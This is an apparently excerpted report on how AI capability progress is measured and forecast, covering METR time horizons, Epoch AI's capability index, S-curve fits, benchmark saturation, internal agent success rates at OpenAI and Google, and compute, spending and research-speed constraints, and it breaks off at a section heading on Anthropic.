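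The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. In January, new tasks and a slightly different selection of models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper, although neither model had changed. The November update changed the tasks again, so part of any difference from earlier figures may come from the new tasks.

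### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

METR tests models on one set of tasks, whereas the ECI combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks. Few of those benchmarks cover both GPT-4 and the best models of 2026, so the ECI links them with item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers: the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a slope *a* that determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

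expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* is expected to score 50%. If *a*(*C* − *D*) is 1, the expected score is 73%, and at 2 it is 88%. An algorithm searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may never have been tested on the same benchmark, but models in between were tested on both older and newer ones, and these overlaps put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

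New benchmarks can be added to the index as old ones become too easy, so it stays useful for longer than any single test. The disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that its scores aren't tied to anything outside the tests. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of a person's work, whereas a score of 150 only shows where a model stands relative to other models.

### Eight curves on four measures

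Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing eight curves on four measures. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The simplest of the eight curves was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Two others let the rate change once, either between models with and without reasoning or at a date the algorithm selected. The remaining five accelerated by different amounts, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

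A curve with enough free parameters can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways and checked whether leaving out single observations changed the ranking of the curves.

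The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. A pair of straight lines fit all three best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

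WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best and no sign of a speed-up. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

The three measures that sped up draw mostly on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. For a firm that wants help with both code and contracts, the trend is therefore likely to describe progress on code better. The pace may be even faster on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, where METR estimated that scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes'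 *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The tests may also have contributed to the speed-up in 2024. Many of the benchmarks introduced around then consist of mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. METR's set could have a similar effect because it combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If success on the longer tasks responds more sharply to small improvements, steady progress would appear to accelerate when the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If so, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it looks. WeirdML, a single test that doesn't combine task sets in this way, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well.

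None of the eight curves levels off. The comparison is good evidence that these measures sped up after 2023, but it did not test whether they follow an S-curve.

### The S-curve hypothesis

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's original time horizons for the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so if this fit is right, growth has been slowing since then. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve but placed its inflection far in the future.

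The S-curve also fitted the data more closely, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted the S-curve by minimising that error, measured in minutes, whereas METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring in minutes gives the most recent models much more weight. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about 26 times as much to the squared error as missing GPT-4's by half.

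They then proposed a reason for progress to follow such a path. In their second model, a language model's horizon is the product of a base component, which stands for pretraining and ordinary post-training, and a reasoning component, which counts only for models trained to reason:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve. The base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models came out, and the reasoning component was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, the overall curve kept looking exponential because reasoning took over as growth from the base component slowed. Without another breakthrough of similar size, growth would soon fade.

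Ge and colleagues presented their work as a competing hypothesis that showed how fragile the forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They tested each curve on the same data they had fitted it to, because there were too few AI models to hold any back. Their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and they did not prove that its components multiply.

The single S-curve did predict a specific ceiling. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here fell in early June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the curve must have passed through roughly 105 to 115 minutes in early June. That puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half to four hours.

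Models have since gone well past the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours on the same original tasks, though with a wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. A working week is about ten times the ceiling. The tasks changed between these measurements, but no plausible adjustment for that would account for such a large difference.

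The two-part model has done little better. Its projection stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, then fell below it. In early 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about twice that, so measured horizons have exceeded both projections.

### Why early data cannot settle the matter

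The failure of that S-curve doesn't show that there is no ceiling, only that any ceiling is higher than the one Ge and colleagues found. For an S-curve with early growth rate *r* and ceiling *K*, the growth rate at any level *y* is

growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

When a quantity follows a logistic S-curve, its percentage growth rate is the original rate multiplied by 1 − y/K, where y is its current value and K is its ceiling. It grows at 99% of the original rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at a tenth, 50% at half, and 10% at nine tenths. The same factor is the ratio of the S-curve to the exponential it started out as, so at a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve is 10% below that exponential.

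METR's data are too imprecise to show a 10% slowdown in growth. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is more than twice the estimate, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a margin of 107 to 161. Moving from the bottom of an S-curve to a tenth of its ceiling would lengthen that doubling time to about 146 days, which is well within the margin.

If the current horizon is 40 hours, a ceiling of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, would have slowed growth by 2% so far. A ceiling of 400 hours would have slowed it by 10%. A ceiling of 80 hours would already have halved it, and METR would probably have noticed. The data are therefore evidence against a ceiling just above present horizons, but they provide very little evidence about a higher one.

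Any warning of a plateau would also come late. An S-curve takes about 3.2 times its early doubling time to climb from 10% to 50% of its ceiling. That is nearly two years if the doubling time is seven months. If it is 3.6 months, the climb takes less than a year, and offices keep computers longer than that.

Moss (2026) reached a similar conclusion statistically in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Four reasonable models of the trend fitted METR's results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

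A series of S-curves can also produce exponential growth that lasts much longer than any one of them. When several factors multiply, their growth rates add, so a new factor can make up for the slowing growth of one that is near its ceiling. Suppose that a new method arrives every 21 months and that each one eventually makes the horizon eight times as long. Eight is three doublings, so the horizon doubles every seven months on average, and if the curves overlap enough, the total looks like a smooth exponential. If new methods stop arriving, the horizon levels off once the last one has had its full effect.

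Ge and colleagues proved a related result for a fixed set of S-curves multiplied together. The product grows exponentially until the first curve passes its inflection point, slows further as each of the others does, and levels off after the last. They read METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will keep coming. That seems a fair description, and it shifts the argument from the shape of the trend line to what produces new methods. The line contains almost no information about where new methods come from.

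### Disputes about the time horizon

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step for a model as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂(t) in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that they fitted to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks.

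The curve relating task length to difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task in the set is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks held out from the fitting, this method scored better on average than a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. It changed the estimates most for GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

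This criticism concerns what the steps mean, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's underlying ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight line may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of human working time. They also warn that if the method is extended to tasks of a week or a month, those tasks could be unusually easy or hard for their length, as the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were. If so, a sudden jump or stall in the horizon might reflect the tasks more than the models.

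METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also disputed. METR treats these times as exact, even though they often rest on a few people, and in January it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis posted on LessWrong in late November, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were far less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

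Such errors don't change the doubling time because they affect all the models alike. If METR's times are all double what they should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the ratio between one year's horizon and the next stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the trend. For instance, METR may have found stronger engineers for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

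The method gives different numbers for other subjects. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies it to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that one benchmark, dependent on the choice of puzzles and human baseline. A buyer can put some trust in the claim that horizons on software tasks double every few months, but much less in the claim that a model can do a week's work.

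### The shape depends on the axis

The time horizon has grown exponentially while the ECI has risen in straight lines, which looks like a disagreement about the pace of progress. It is mostly a difference of units. METR's formula can be rewritten in terms of the horizon *h*, and the ECI's formula can be put in the same form:

- METR: ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)
- ECI: ln(score / (1 − score)) = a(C − D)

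The two equations are the same, except that one uses the logarithm of the horizon for capability and the logarithm of human time for difficulty. If capability in this sense rises by the same amount each year, the horizon is multiplied by the same factor each year. So a straight line on a capability chart and an exponential on a horizon chart can describe the same models improving at the same pace.

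Capability has no natural unit, so neither chart is the true one. Ratios between index scores mean little, as with degrees Celsius. Nobody has found a way to show that going from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large a gain in capability as going from 140 to 150. The formula sets the spacing, and a different formula that fits the benchmark scores equally well could space the models differently.

Hours are a more solid measure for some purposes, since employers pay for work by the hour, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to odd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6's is nearly seven hours longer. If hours measured capability, two and a half months of work at Anthropic would have added more of it than the whole previous history of computing. This may have more to do with people than with AI. The time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder, so even a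 learner who improves steadily would gain hours at an exponential rate.

Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the measure. Whether it has stopped depends much less on the choice of scale, because if new models were no better than old ones, both the horizon and its logarithm would be flat. As of November 2026, neither is flat. A buyer can also avoid choosing a scale by asking whether a model can do a particular job at an acceptable error rate. High benchmark scores don't guarantee that it can. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

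### Saturated benchmarks and plateaus

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. On a chart, saturation looks just like a plateau in capability. For example, if a model starts at 50% and its capability rises by one unit a year on the scale of the ECI's formula, with a slope of 1, its scores in the following years are 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The annual gain shrinks from 23 points to about one, although the model improves by the same amount every year.

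The highest possible score can also be well below 100%, because some tests contain wrong answers or unclear instructions that prevent any model from earning full marks. In January, METR removed 15 of its tasks and changed 53, in some cases because the description was confusing or the scoring program scored answers incorrectly.

Saturation affects a time horizon differently, by making the estimate less precise. When a model fails few of the tasks, there is little data to locate the fitted curve's 50% point and the margin of error widens, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old chart then gained no points from May to November 2026 because METR had stopped adding models to it. Anyone who read that gap as a plateau would have been wrong by the end of the year.

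A harder test of the same skill can help distinguish a saturated test from a real plateau. If the harder test still separates new models from old ones, as METR's longer tasks did in November, the easier test was saturated. It would be evidence of a real plateau if new models from several developers failed to improve for a year or more on tests where they still had plenty of room. Even on WeirdML, where progress never sped up, scores have kept rising at a steady rate.

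A firm's own work can also be saturated. Suppose it tests models on 200 of its old contracts, and the model on its office machine catches every problem its lawyers caught. Better models can't improve that result by much, so the firm may reasonably ignore frontier models for this job. The programming work is different if the firm keeps giving the model larger projects, because the test then gets harder each year as models improve.

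## How AI performs in real research work

Office work often lacks the complete instructions and scoring program that come with benchmark tasks. Some of the best evidence on how models perform without them comes from AI companies, which in 2026 began to publish how well their agents do on jobs from their own researchers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and reading the results as it goes. AI research is very different from reading contracts, but the researchers assigned these jobs because they needed the results, not to test a model.

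### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI's 18 November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

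Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. That 54-point difference is more than twice the gain on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. Some of it may reflect the length of the jobs, but both figures come from one company's agents in the same few months. The overall trend alone would have been a poor guide to either kind of work.

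An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI described the method in an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, sorted tasks into successes and failures. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks were probably the hardest to check, so the published rates may mainly describe work that is easier to check. OpenAI updated its method before the November report, and the details may have changed.

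"Unaided" is also a strict standard. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent once and gets six hours of work out of it benefits a lot, but that task doesn't count towards the 35%. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents that so often fail on their own. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

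OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise in the success rate since March isn't a pure measure of capability. The bias could go either way. People give better agents harder tasks, which lowers the success rate, and the September post found researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But people also learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it, which raises the rate.

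Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. This figure measures human involvement, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. A change that needed one short correction presumably counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote. The figure is also for a single date, so it can't be used to judge the trend.

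### Tests of judgment

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where no program can check the answer, such as choosing a research direction. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI capability and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These two statements conflict somewhat, and the first is probably too harsh a summary of a borderline pass. The ratings are coarse, but they have improved over the past year.

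In another METR task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) lists among its September tests of Opus 5.5. No program can decide whether an argument is good, so the models' ratings have to be compared with human ones.

METR saw a similar weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. Of METR's 38 hardest software tasks, the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, however, METR (2026) saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate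 AI research.

Even when a program can check an AI's answer, it may miss things that matter to the person who asked. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR ran the automatic tests that human programmers had written for their own solutions, then looked at whether the projects could use the agent's code. Often the code worked but needed more tests, different formatting or a clean-up before anyone could accept it. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate what agents can do, and warned against reading much into the exact numbers. The model is now old, but the scoring method still has this problem.

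METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to stay difficult to establish. That matters for the firm with the contracts, because whether a clause is risky depends partly on judgment. The firm has much less evidence about AI progress on judging clauses than on programming.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons based on benchmarks with those he found in internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than expected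 from the benchmark trend. He attributes the gap to the need for benchmark tasks to have results that a program can score, which favours well-defined problems over messy ones.

Naam estimates the benchmark side of his ratios by converting ECI scores into METR time horizons. For the best models of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he says is 133 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

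OpenAI's success rates lead to a figure similar to twelve minutes, even though the agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. This assumes that each band of tasks can be represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, and that success falls with length along the kind of curve METR uses. These two points determine the curve for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
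|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is about what one would expect. In October, success fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so a task has to be very short before agents succeed 80% of the time. Length is probably not the main reason these agents fail, since a vague request or a missing password can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a three-hour one.

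However, the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is much shorter than any of the tasks used to calculate it. If the October rates had been 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would have doubled to 34 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have risen only to 2.6 hours. Success rates for shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate more reliable.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours also looks too high. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's paper on the method, found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week therefore suggests an 80% horizon of around eight hours. That is about 40 times Naam's 12 minutes, rather than the 133 times that 26.7 hours would imply. The ratios of 33 and 41 are a better guide because they compare each company's internal results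 with an estimate for a matching model rather than with the best model available.

### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong index to start from. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year while METR's horizon has doubled about every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to roughly four points. If a model's ECI score overstates its ability on long tasks by four points, the ratio is twice what it should be. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so an error of about 21 points would be needed to explain it. That is roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the choice of index could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it.

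Direct measurements of the horizon can vary widely with the scoring rules. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored certain attempts. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Even the lowest would correspond to an 80% horizon of more than two hours, over ten times Naam's 12 minutes.

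The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with length among METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's internal work, a slight improvement could lift the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case OpenAI's and Google's figures would understate what the best models do in practice. Outsiders can't test this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence and supports the view that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, perhaps by a factor of two. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible and asks Anthropic to publish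 data as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic is ahead, the gap may be smaller at Anthropic, but OpenAI's results would not change.

The remaining objection is that researchers sometimes ask for the impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures would raise the 80% horizon in the table from 16 to 44 minutes and reduce a ratio of 33 to about 12. A fifth is only an assumption, but even this big correction leaves a large gap.

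Nobody seems to dispute that some gap exists. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original set, but people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### Lower, slower or stopping

A gap between benchmarks and real work could mean that models are less capable at real work than on tests, that they are improving more slowly at real work, or that their improvement is coming to an end. Only the last would be a plateau.

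There is strong evidence that AI's time horizon is shorter in real research work than on benchmarks. At 50% success, OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of 2.2 hours, while the benchmark figure for a model like GPT-6 Astra is a working week, about 18 times as long. Gaps this large also exist between benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks.

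Yet those shorter horizons were growing at similar rates, and METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. When two quantities grow exponentially at the same rate, the smaller trails the larger by a fixed time. If AI's horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as on the benchmarks, a ratio of 33 would put it about 18 months behind.

The data suggest but don't establish that AI's reliability in real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark trend. In the table, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent pace but faster than its original estimate of seven months. The 80% horizon barely moves, which agrees with Naam. But it would have grown by a factor of 2.7 if each of October's success rates had been two percentage points higher, and Naam's comparison covers only about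 four months. If researchers were also giving AI harder tasks of the same length, both horizons understate the improvement.

Naam's ratios don't support the claim that improvement is stopping. In seven months, the success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on longer ones. Even if every ratio is correct, agents could still become much more useful over the life of an office computer.

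### Reliability on the buyer's own tasks

The time a firm saves depends on how often the model succeeds and on how long it takes to find out whether it did. Suppose that a job takes *T* hours by hand, that checking the model's result takes *c* hours, and that the model succeeds with probability *p*. If an employee checks every result and redoes the failures from scratch, then

hours saved per job = p × T − c

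If an AI model attempts a three-hour programming job and an employee can check the result in 20 minutes, a 46% success rate saves the firm about an hour per job on average. A 79% success rate saves two hours, and a 25% rate still saves 25 minutes. The model can fail most of the time and still be worth using because its failures take little time to find.

Contracts are different, since the only way to be sure that the model has missed nothing is to read the contract. If a review takes three hours by hand and checking the model's review takes two, the firm needs a success rate of 67% to break even. At 46%, it loses more than half an hour on each contract. The large savings come only when the model is reliable enough for the firm to stop checking every result, and a rise in the 50% horizon from a day to a week doesn't show whether the model is that reliable.

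A test on the firm's own old contracts is more informative if it is large enough. If a model misses nothing in 20 contracts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it misses nothing in 200, the upper limit falls to 1.5%. Those limits apply only if future contracts resemble the old ones, and the test would not reveal problems that the lawyers also missed.

The test should use a model that the office machine can run. OpenAI's success rates come from some of the strongest agents, with very large budgets. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, so two days' use would nearly pay for the $4,999 DGX Spark. An open-weight model on that machine will probably do worse at the same jobs. The firm can rent many of these models by the token, so it can run the test before it buys hardware.

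## What could slow or speed up the trend

Developers have improved their models by buying more computing power, finding more training data, extending reinforcement learning and inventing better algorithms. Progress could slow as these run short, which could happen at a different time for each. AI now does part of the research, which could speed up progress. In late 2026, one leading developer began to slow down on purpose.

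### Computing capacity and the money for it

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by his colleague Josh You, counts only the chips sold each quarter. The combined computing power of those chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The lower figure is the better guide to the future because total capacity is mostly the sum of past sales. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate. Newer systems also get more work out of the same computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times while computing power grew only 2.6 times.

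The computation that developers use to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so OpenAI's largest known training run grew roughly threefold a year over three and a half years, slower than the long-run rate. These figures are rough, and about half of the notable models have no estimate.

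Physical limits seem to leave room for larger training runs until about 2030. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electric power as the tightest constraint. That is about 210 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The largest run would reach that size in a little under four years if compute grew 4.3-fold a year, or in about five years if it grew threefold a year.

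Money may run short sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic to $640 billion a year, more than three times the nearly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). A third year would take it to about $2.6 trillion. Spending can hardly keep growing that fast for more than two or three years, however good the models become.

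The trend depends on revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But customers will keep paying only if they benefit. In November 2026 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts every five years, concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel could not find AI's effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

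If spending stopped growing, progress would slow enough for buyers to notice, but it would not plateau. At the recent rate, a dollar would still buy about 49% more computing power each year. If algorithms also kept making each unit of computation three times as effective each year, the reducible loss would halve about every 31 months, compared with every 19 months when computation grows fourfold a year.

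### Electric power and memory chips

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power needed for the largest training runs was roughly doubling every year. Local opposition has since become a problem for data centre builders. In November 2026, US voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Constantin reports. This matters for the whole industry because about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Companies can still build in places the votes didn't cover, so the votes are more likely to cause delays and raise costs than to set a firm limit on growth.

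The memory shortage that has made office machines more expensive could also slow the growth of computing capacity. New memory factories take years to build, so the slowdown could last well into the period a buyer has to plan for. But developers with a lot of money will probably feel the shortage later than everyone else.

### Data, reinforcement learning and algorithms

According to one estimate, the public stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. The central figure is 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The AI100 panel also considers new, high-quality data scarce. Leading developers rarely publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how near they are to the limit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training loss fell during 2026, which is some evidence that a shortage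 of text isn't holding them back yet.

A predicted slowdown in reinforcement learning has not shown up so far. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation to train o3 to reason as it had for o1. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (You, 2025) pointed out that increases of that size every few months would soon make reasoning training as large as the biggest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training computation in general. More than a year later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Nobody knows when developers will run short of tasks that a program can score, or how far skills learned on them will carry over to work such as reviewing contracts.

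Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. There is no known limit to these improvements. Better methods can also replace a good deal of scale. By McCandlish's figure, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a ninth of the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra. But researchers use up the easy improvements first, so keeping the same pace takes more and more research effort.

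### How AI could speed up its own development

AI can supply some of that effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic training data. If better models speed up research, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, a process usually called recursive self-improvement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress:

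1. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole speed-up in effective compute, so they must improve more than twice as fast. With the growth rates used above, fourfold for computation and threefold for algorithms, the factor is about 3.3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
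3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the necessary amount of labour keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as fast. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

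The calculation also shows why a large boost to individual researchers can have only a modest effect on the models. The process keeps accelerating only if the research effort that each new model adds rises faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

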